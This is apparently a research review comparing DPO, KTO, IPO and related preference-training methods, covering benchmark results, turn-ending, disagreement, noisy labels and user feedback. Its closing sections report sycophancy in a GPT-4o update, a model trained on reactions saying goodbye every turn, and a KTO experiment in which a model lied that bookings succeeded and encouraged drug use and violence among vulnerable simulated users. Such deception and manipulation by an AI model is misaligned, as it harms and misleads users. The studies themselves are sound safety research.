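The researchers trained three versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which has about 63,000 pairs: the pretrained model with no SFT, a model that had been through SFT on UltraChat (conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo), and the instruction-tuned model that Mistral released. They also tested contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which learns from pairs without a reference model and adds the SFT loss on the chosen response.

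| Method | After SFT | Without SFT | From the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | 7.08 |

In Saeidi and colleagues' MT-Bench results, DPO scores 0.10 higher than KTO after SFT. When training starts from the instruction-tuned model, IPO scores highest and KTO ties with DPO. These results contradict their statement that KTO beats the other methods in both cases.

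None of these leads means much. GPT-4 could produce a difference of 0.10 by scoring 16 of the 160 answers one point higher. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* similarly reports that people often attributed small MT-Bench differences to noise in the tuning runs for Zephyr, an early DPO model built on Mistral 7B.

The drop without SFT is much larger. IPO lost 3.07 points, DPO 1.83 and KTO 0.55. These results come from a different team and agree with the KTO paper's results on Llama models, so this is the best-supported difference between the methods in these tests. It doesn't clearly favor single labels over pairs, though, because CPO also learns from pairs and lost only 0.34. CPO's loss includes SFT on the chosen responses, so it never really goes without SFT, but its result shows that a method can learn from pairs and still lose little without a separate SFT stage.

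The table also gives the instruction-tuned model's scores for each turn, and includes scores for the same model after further SFT on UltraChat.

| Training | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.78 | 7.16 |
| DPO | 7.61 | 7.42 |
| IPO | 7.88 | 7.32 |
| KTO | 7.66 | 7.36 |

On the first question, only IPO scored higher than SFT. On the follow-up question, all three methods did, by 0.16 to 0.26, with DPO slightly ahead of the other two. Preference training may therefore help a model more on follow-up questions than on first questions.

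IPO's small overall lead comes from the mathematics questions rather than everyday conversation. It scored 4.6 on mathematics, against 3.4 for KTO and 3.3 for DPO. Mathematics is one of eight areas, so this adds about 0.15 to IPO's average. Its overall lead is only 0.09, so without the mathematics questions IPO would be slightly behind.

When Saeidi and colleagues varied the size of the training set for the SFT model, every method did best with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. A comparison at a single size may therefore test one method near its best size and another well above its own.

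### Equal settings and equal tuning

Saeidi and colleagues trained every method for one epoch with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. Using the same settings may not make the comparison fair, because a setting that suits one loss may suit another badly. DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates, as Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The study's learning rate is DPO's default and a tenth of what KTO's creators recommend for models of about this size, so KTO might have scored higher with its own settings.

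IPO's result is even harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report whether the code summed log-probabilities or averaged them over tokens. With averaging, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would require a very large change from the reference model, and the effect might be worst in a model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation. The score of 3.11 may therefore reflect a poor choice of $\beta$ as much as a weakness in IPO.

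The same ambiguity affected a comparison by Hugging Face in January 2024. Its researchers trained two chat models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, with all three losses at ten values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.9, and scored them on MT-Bench. They used a version of KTO written for pairs, so this was not a test of unpaired data either. The first results for IPO came from code that summed log-probabilities over the tokens. After consulting IPO's creators, the researchers changed one line of the code to average them instead. When they ran IPO again, its place in the ranking changed, and it scored about level with DPO and ahead of KTO.

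*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful tuning. It compares eight methods, each tried with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The base models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, went through SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. GPT models judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

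DPO and IPO performed almost identically after this. On ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.6% after SFT to 19.0% with DPO and 19.1% with IPO. IPO therefore seems to have done worse than DPO after SFT in Saeidi and colleagues' test because of the settings used.

KTO isn't among the eight methods, but a close relative is. APO-Zero has the loss

$$-\sigma(\beta s_w)+\sigma(\beta s_l),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Adding 1 gives exactly KTO's loss on a split pair when both weights are 1 and the baseline is fixed at zero. Since fixing the baseline at zero barely changed KTO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate, APO-Zero is a reasonable stand-in for KTO on this kind of test.

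It scored 17.3% on ArenaHard with Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7 points behind DPO, but the confidence intervals overlap. The pattern across methods is clearer. Gorbatovski and colleagues sort the eight methods into four "pairwise" ones, whose losses depend on the difference between two responses, and four "pointwise" ones, which score each response separately. DPO and IPO are pairwise, and APO-Zero is pointwise. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the separation between the groups gave a p-value of 0.014 (one in 70) on every measure, the lowest possible with two groups of four. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the groups were hard to tell apart.

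This is the reverse of the order in the KTO paper, although the starting model was nearly the same. For their tests on UltraFeedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues also used a Mistral 7B model that had been through SFT on UltraChat. DPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by only 1.4 points, far less than KTO did. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs on Mistral 7B, the win rate rose from 3.6% after SFT to above 18% with each of the four pairwise methods, including DPO. The models scored differently after SFT, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But 1.4 points is so far below a gain of more than 14 that the DPO run in the KTO paper was probably well short of the best DPO can do.

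This doesn't mean that DPO beats KTO, because KTO ran at DPO's learning rate in that paper too. Both methods may have been well short of their best, and we can't tell from the comparison which would gain more from tuning. For ASFT, another pointwise method, adjusting $\beta$ alone added 8.3 points to the length-corrected win rate on Llama 3.1 8B. That is more than the gap of about 5 points between IPO and two of the other pointwise methods, which trailed it.

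Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT. Most methods needed only 5% to 10% of UltraChat to reach at least 95% of their full score, and 5% is about 10,400 conversations. With only 1–5%, DPO and IPO were among the better methods. The collapse of DPO and IPO that Saeidi and colleagues found without SFT therefore matters mainly to developers who skip SFT entirely, which is unusual in practice.

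### Other teams' results for KTO and DPO

Outside the KTO paper, KTO has no consistent lead over DPO. On the Anthropic dialogues, KTO beat DPO on both of Yin and colleagues' Llama 2 models but lost to it on Mistral 7B, and it also did worse than DPO in Jung and colleagues' tests. In a student thesis, Khnaisser (2024) reports that DPO did better than KTO on all three tasks, using preferences from an automatic ranking of the model's outputs instead of from people.

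Most of these teams had a method of their own to promote. KTO was the new method in one paper and a baseline in two others, and researchers tend to spend more effort on getting their own method to work. In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless chose a learning rate that favoured DPO, and they write that no single loss is best everywhere. They expect DPO to do better than KTO on pairs with little noise and few contradictions. But they also used benchmark scores to justify details of KTO's design, such as the shape of the value curve, while keeping DPO in its standard form. Saeidi and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues were not promoting any of the three methods as their own.

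### What the benchmarks miss

Judges often favour longer replies, which can change which method wins. AlpacaEval 2 reports both a raw win rate and one corrected for length. The table uses results from Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests to compare IPO on Mistral 7B with SimPO, a pairwise method that uses no reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
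|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 24.52 | 21.80 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 23.05 | 23.25 | 22.3 |

IPO had the best length-corrected score of all eight methods, but it trailed SimPO on the raw score and by more than six points on ArenaHard. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on the score reported. The KTO paper's main AlpacaEval 2 comparison with DPO gives only the raw rate, but length is unlikely to explain KTO's lead there because KTO tends to keep replies short.

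The choice of training data can also inflate scores. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 models judge MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard. A model trained on UltraFeedback therefore learns to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly, which is also what these benchmarks measure. According to Interconnects, further DPO training on UltraFeedback keeps raising scores on tests like AlpacaEval, whose results it calls "vibey". This doesn't obviously help one of the three methods over the others, but it makes all of their gains look larger than users might find them. The KTO paper's human evaluation avoids the problem because people supplied both the preferences and the judgements.

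MT-Bench's conversations also have only two turns, and half or more of its areas test knowledge and reasoning more than conversation. Some of its questions are too easy to separate good models. In Saeidi and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B scored 9.95 out of 10 on the humanities after KTO, the same as GPT-4. On reasoning, it scored 5.4 and GPT-4 scored 9. The two models tied on the humanities because their scores were near the maximum, not because Mistral 7B was as capable as GPT-4 in that area.

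AlpacaEval 2 uses single requests, so it doesn't test whether a model remembers what the user said earlier, asks a sensible question or adjusts its response when the user objects. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that judging the trained models properly would require testing them in real use. All the models here are also small or old by current standards, with at most 30 billion parameters.

### Split pairs and single labels

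Most comparisons so far train the methods on the same data, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the loss. But this leaves out the case where a developer has no pairs, which is the main reason to choose KTO.

KTO's creators expected single labels to be a weaker signal but hoped to make up for this by using more of them, since they are cheaper and faster to collect. None of the comparisons above tests this, because KTO gets no more responses than DPO in any of them.

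KTO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by just 0.9 points when it was trained on only one response per prompt. Its scores in conversation therefore don't depend on having both responses, although the labels still came from comparisons.

KTO did less well in Jung and colleagues' test with ratings of individual responses, which are closer to the feedback a chatbot receives. It failed to improve a small model on two of three datasets, though again at a low learning rate. The researchers couldn't compare it with DPO because the data contained no pairs.

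## Why might single labels change how a model converses?

Chatbot users usually see one reply at a time, so most of the feedback they give is a label on a single reply. A developer who trains on that feedback instead of annotators' comparisons changes both the loss and what the labels measure. The change in loss might affect how a model learns to end its turn, how it handles disagreement among users, and how much it learns from wrong labels, while the new labels might reward different behaviour than the comparisons did.

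### Why conversations contain few pairs

Suppose two users ask whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One gets a useful reply and asks how to reheat the rice. The other gets a vague reply and repeats the question. These two replies answer the same prompt, so someone could compare them to form a pair. The model's next replies can't be paired this way, because their prompts include the conversation so far, and the two conversations now differ.

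Comparing the conversations as wholes only partly solves this. Take a conversation that opens with a prompt $x_1$ and a reply $y_1$. The user's next message turns this into a longer prompt, $x_2$, and the model replies again. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the log-ratios of the two replies, and $r$ the reward for the whole conversation. With a KL penalty on each reply, the optimal policy satisfies

$$r=\beta(s_1+s_2)+\beta\log Z(x_1)+\beta\Big(\log Z(x_2)-\mathbb{E}\big[\log Z(x_2)\mid x_1,y_1\big]\Big).$$

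If two conversations open with the same question, $\log Z(x_1)$ cancels between them, but the last bracket doesn't. It measures whether the user's next message put the model in a better or worse position than expected after $y_1$. If one user follows up with an easy question and another with a very hard one, the first conversation will probably go better even if the model replied equally well in both. The bracket would be zero if the model's reply determined what the user said next.

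Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, also identify the partition function as the obstacle to using DPO over several turns. Their method, DMPO, replaces the usual KL penalty with a constraint on how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. This makes the partition function the same in every situation, so it cancels. DMPO also normalises for length, since the two conversations in a pair may have different numbers of turns. It did well on three sets of agent tasks, in which a model acts step by step in an environment rather than holding an ordinary chat.

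Developers can also create pairs by branching a conversation. *Playpen* (2025), which trains models on dialogue games, matched successful turns with unsuccessful ones that followed exactly the same history. This gave about 86,000 pairs, compared with 10,000 from matching whole games with the same starting point. The method relies on replaying a game from any turn, which isn't possible in a conversation with a real user. Meta has annotators chat with its AI characters and offers them two replies at each turn, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). These pairs are valid, but they record annotators' preferences rather than users'. Users sometimes ask a chatbot to regenerate its reply, which leaves two replies to one prompt in the log, but the request alone doesn't show that the second was better.

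A preference pair that covers only one turn may not teach the model much about later turns. *SDPO* (2025) studied agents that pursue social goals in dialogue, and tracked the gap in probability between good and bad stretches of conversation during training. Ordinary DPO widened this gap at the first turn where the two differed but barely changed it at later turns. SDPO therefore applies the loss to a segment of several turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses human comparisons of entire conversations.

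A multi-turn version of KTO doesn't need a matching conversation. It can add up the log-ratios of the model's replies and compare the total with a baseline, though every partition function then remains in the score. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes multi-turn versions of DPO and KTO that apply the losses to whole solutions to mathematics problems. In one example, multi-turn preference training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 77.5% to 83.9%. It is unclear whether this gain would carry over to chat, where each user decides what to ask next.

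### Learning to end a turn

Chat models end each reply with an end-of-turn marker, a special token that signals the user's turn. A pretrained model that hasn't been through SFT may have rarely seen this marker. It has learned to continue text, and in a transcript the text after a reply is usually the user's next message. This could explain why models trained with DPO but no SFT rambled and invented user turns. DPO doesn't necessarily correct this, because its loss can improve while the chosen reply, including the marker, becomes less likely.

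A small drop in the log-probability of the end-of-turn marker would be enough to make a model write several extra exchanges. Suppose that after each complete reply, a model ends its turn with probability 0.5 and otherwise writes another exchange. On average it writes one extra exchange. If the marker's probability falls to 0.2, the average rises to four. This fall lowers the chosen reply's log-ratio by only 0.9 nats, so the margin over the rejected reply can easily keep growing.

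The marker that ends each reply could lose probability because it appears in both the chosen and the rejected reply. DPO raises its probability after the chosen reply and lowers it after the rejected one, with equal weight. If the network represents the two endings similarly, these effects roughly cancel, and DPO doesn't teach the model to stop. In SFT, by contrast, every example makes the marker more likely.

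KTO starts out no better than DPO in this respect. Before training, all log-ratios and the baseline are zero, so with both label weights at 1, KTO's first step on a split pair points in the same direction as DPO's and is half as large. The methods differ once both replies have lost probability. DPO still pushes one reply up and the other down with equal strength. With log-ratios of −8 and −13, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a baseline of zero, KTO pushes the desirable reply up with a factor of 0.21 and the undesirable one down with a factor of 0.17, so anything the replies share, including the marker, gets a small net push upwards.

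The MT-Bench scores without SFT fit this account. They fell most for DPO and IPO, which depend only on the margin, and far less for KTO and for CPO, which includes an SFT loss. Directly raising the probability of the good reply seems to help, and a method can do this with or without pairs. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) mentions the same remedy for DPO when preferred conversations lose probability. It also computes the multi-turn DPO loss only on tokens the model wrote, because including the user's messages would train the model to write them too.

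A deployed chatbot provides some evidence that the end-of-turn marker matters. Meta's models occasionally repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. Nie and colleagues removed end-of-turn markers from the DPO loss, searched for prompts that triggered the problem, and penalised long replies during reinforcement learning. Endless replies became 57.8% less common. The team made all three changes together, so we can't tell how much removing the markers contributed. The models had also already been through SFT.

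Removing more than the marker can make replies worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism intervention, tried excluding every token the chosen and rejected replies shared. Replies became longer and more repetitive, and a score on its test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell from 92.31 to 87.91. The paper suggests that shared tokens provide context the model needs. Meta removed only one kind of shared token, so the two results don't conflict.

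Researchers could easily test the turn-ending explanation by running DPO and KTO without SFT and tracking the marker's probability after complete replies. If the probability stayed high under DPO while the replies grew longer, the explanation would be wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the length of replies, but we can't tell from length alone whether the model stopped using the marker or gave longer answers before using it.

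### When users disagree

Some users want a chatbot to ask a clarifying question before it drafts an email, while others want the draft immediately. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem about such disagreements and suggest that it helps explain KTO's good results. They assume that only two replies exist, and that a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$. DPO's optimal policy then satisfies

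$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first factor is $1.5^{10}\approx58$. DPO's optimum still gives the minority's reply the higher probability if that reply is more than about 58 times as likely as the majority's under the reference model. The table gives this threshold for other values.

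| Majority | Threshold at $\beta=0.1$ | Threshold at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.05 million | 16 |

A factor of 58 is only about 4 nats. Two 200-token replies differ by that much if one is 0.02 nats per token more likely than the other. When the majority is narrow, DPO could therefore fairly often leave the minority's reply more likely than the majority's.

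Suppose 60% of users prefer the clarifying question, but the reference model is 100 times more likely to write the draft than to ask it. DPO's optimal policy raises the question's probability from 1% to 37%, so the draft remains more common. According to the theorem, each KTO update makes the question more likely relative to the draft, whatever the starting odds.

This compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO step, but DPO's first step also favours the majority. If $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-p$. At the start of training this is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, so raising $u$ lowers the loss. Later, by the time the two replies are equally likely, DPO has started to push back towards the draft, while KTO still pushes towards the question with 99% of its initial strength. A short training run might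 never reach this point.

The theorem's conclusion also depends on KTO weighting desirable and undesirable replies equally, and loss aversion can reverse it. If a thumbs-down counts twice as much as a thumbs-up, the 40% who dislike the question outweigh the 60% who like it. Repeating the proof's calculation with these weights shows that KTO's first step then makes the question less likely whenever the reference model gives it a probability below 20%.

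The theorem also doesn't describe a chatbot's log very well, because it applies to data in which both replies appear equally often. If the log came from the reference model, about one reply in 100 would be the question. Suppose 60% of the users who saw the question approved, and 40% of those who saw the draft did. KTO's first step would still favour the question, but the push per labelled reply would be only about 4% as strong as with equal numbers of both.

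Over a long run, KTO might make a chatbot's style more uniform, because it keeps moving the model towards whatever most users like. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always favouring the majority's preferences conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also warn that users' preferences could become more alike, since the models they talk to influence what they like.

Disagreement between annotators may not do much harm to methods based on Bradley-Terry, the model behind DPO. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set, then trained Bradley-Terry reward models either on the unanimous pairs alone or on every vote, including contradictory ones. On held-out unanimous pairs, one type of reward model was right 70.9% of the time after training on unanimous pairs and 70.6% after training on every vote, compared with 66.8% without training. The experiment tested reward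 models, not how a DPO model converses, but it gives little reason to think that contradictory votes alone would put DPO far behind KTO.

A better test would be to train a model with each method on prompts where researchers know how opinion is divided, then count how often each model gives the majority's reply. If the counts matched after training runs of normal length, the theorem would have little practical importance.

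### Wrong labels and hard examples

Users sometimes press the wrong button, and annotators sometimes misread a reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO tolerates such mistakes well because replies whose log-ratios are far from the baseline have little effect on training. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that advises deleting a Git project folder, other examples may still teach the policy to avoid that advice. As the reply's log-ratio falls further below the baseline, the mistaken label has less and less effect.

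The table shows how the push from one wrong label changes as the policy moves against that label. For DPO and IPO, the wrong label is a pair with the replies swapped, and the left column gives the pair's margin. For KTO, it is a bad reply marked desirable, and the left column gives the reply's log-ratio, with a baseline of zero. Both $\beta$ and $\tau$ are 0.1, and each method's push is scaled to 1 at the start of training.

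| Margin or log-ratio (nats) | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.46 | 3 | 0.79 |
| −30 | 1.91 | 7 | 0.18 |
| −60 | 2.00 | 13 | 0.01 |

DPO's push from the wrong label at most doubles, IPO's grows without limit because its loss is a squared error, and KTO's almost disappears. But KTO's advantage is limited because every log-ratio is zero when training starts (top row), so a wrong label begins with as much influence as a right one. Its push fades only after other examples have moved the policy a long way, and at −10 nats it still has 79% of its original strength. If the same mistake is common enough, the policy may never move against it. In a short run, or with a lower $\beta$, KTO would filter out very little.

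KTO also can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that conflicts with most of the data. Suppose users usually reward confident answers, but a few reward the model for saying "I don't know." If training makes that reply much less likely, KTO will treat the approving labels like wrong ones. The model might become more consistent in conversation but lose rare but useful replies.

The concave version of KTO, which keeps making large updates on examples the model fits badly, lost most of KTO's lead over DPO. This gives the noise explanation some support, but nobody knew which labels in that test were wrong, so the standard curve may have helped for some other reason. Researchers could check this by reversing a known share of the labels. If KTO's advantage over DPO didn't grow as they reversed more, protection from noise would be a poor explanation for it.

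### What users mean by a thumbs-up

Users' clicking habits can't explain results from preference pairs split into single labels, because those labels don't come from user clicks. In a deployed chatbot, though, what the labels mean may affect conversation more than the choice of loss.

The people who leave feedback are a small and unusual sample. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied "love" reactions, a heart that users of Meta's AI assistant can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand received one. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often added them to close a conversation warmly. Most of the other 999 messages were presumably not bad, so a developer who labelled them all undesirable would train on many false labels.

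People who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week later. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which replies would get a heart, and across ten versions of the chat model, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. They then used the classifier's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The next table compares three versions of the model, each tested on at least a million prompts from real users, with helpfulness scored by a separate reward model.

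| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the model learned to say it more often. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye at every turn, usually when the user's message was unclear. Both models trained on hearts ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline. This is direct evidence that labels on single replies can change how a model converses. The researchers used a reward model and reinforcement learning rather than KTO, but KTO would also make liked replies more probable, so a model trained with it could learn the same habit.

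Nie and colleagues found similar problems with a thumbs-up. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that came later, so a model trained to predict their reactions scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative labels varied between uses such as romantic roleplay and image generation, so a model could predict the label from the topic. The predictions also depended too much on how satisfied the user had been before the latest reply. Meta now uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies for training data, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

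Comparisons remove some of these biases. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up is $\sigma(r+m)$, where $r$ is the quality of the reply and $m$ is the user's mood. A reply with $r=0$ gets a thumbs-up 82% of the time when $m=1.5$ and 18% when $m=-1.5$. If the same user compares two replies with qualities of 1 and 0, mood affects both equally and cancels, so the user prefers the better reply 73% of the time in either mood. Topic and earlier turns can cancel in the same way, because both replies follow the same conversation.

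Flattery is a risk with pairs as well as with single labels, because people's preference for agreement doesn't cancel out when one reply flatters the user more than the other. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They also found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested.

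The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model involved users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the role of those ratings is uncertain. In April 2025, OpenAI released and soon withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update included a new reward signal based on the ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't report separate tests of each change. The training used reinforcement learning, so this case provides little evidence about KTO in particular.

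Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new conversations each time. In one setting, a booking tool always failed, and users tended to react badly when the model told them so. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else.

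The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would do so. They attribute the results to the feedback rather than to KTO, and they saw similar behaviour in early experiments with another training method. They expect a more powerful optimiser to make the manipulation more effective.

Written feedback may be a richer source than buttons. When a user replies "No, I meant the other file," the complaint is part of the conversation and can help show what went wrong. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found explicit feedback like this in as many as 30% of the chats they annotated by hand. They then automatically extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations, and models trained on those examples improved on the originals. *User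 Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) is more cautious, and its full title calls user feedback "noisy as a learning signal". In one set of experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote new replies for 20,000 conversations, and a model was trained with SFT to imitate them. KTO on the original feedback served as a baseline.

It can also be hard to tell which reply a written complaint or thumbs rating is about. Suppose a chatbot misunderstands a request in its second reply, and the user gives up with a thumbs-down after the fifth. If a developer marks only the fifth reply as bad, the label may penalize a reasonable answer and miss the one that caused the trouble. If the developer marks all five, four of the labels may be wrong. KTO can train on either set of labels, but its loss can't identify which reply the user was unhappy with.

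Researchers could separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss by collecting two kinds of judgement on the same replies. Some users would rate a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while others would choose between that reply and an alternative. The researchers could then convert the choices to single labels and train one KTO model on each set. If the two models asked questions, flattered users and said goodbye at the same rates as each other, the way users give feedback would matter less than Meta's results suggest.
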